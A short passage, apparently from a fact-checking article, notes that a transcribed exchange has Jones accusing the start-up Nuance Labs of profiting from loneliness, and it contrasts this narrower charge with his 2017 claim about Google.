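The exchange Luciano transcribed doesn't mention Google or Kurzweil. Luciano names Nvidia among the investors in Nuance Labs, but not Google. In the exchange, Jones accused a start-up of making money from loneliness. That is a much smaller charge than his 2017 accusation that Google was building a machine to end free will, and it is far easier to investigate.
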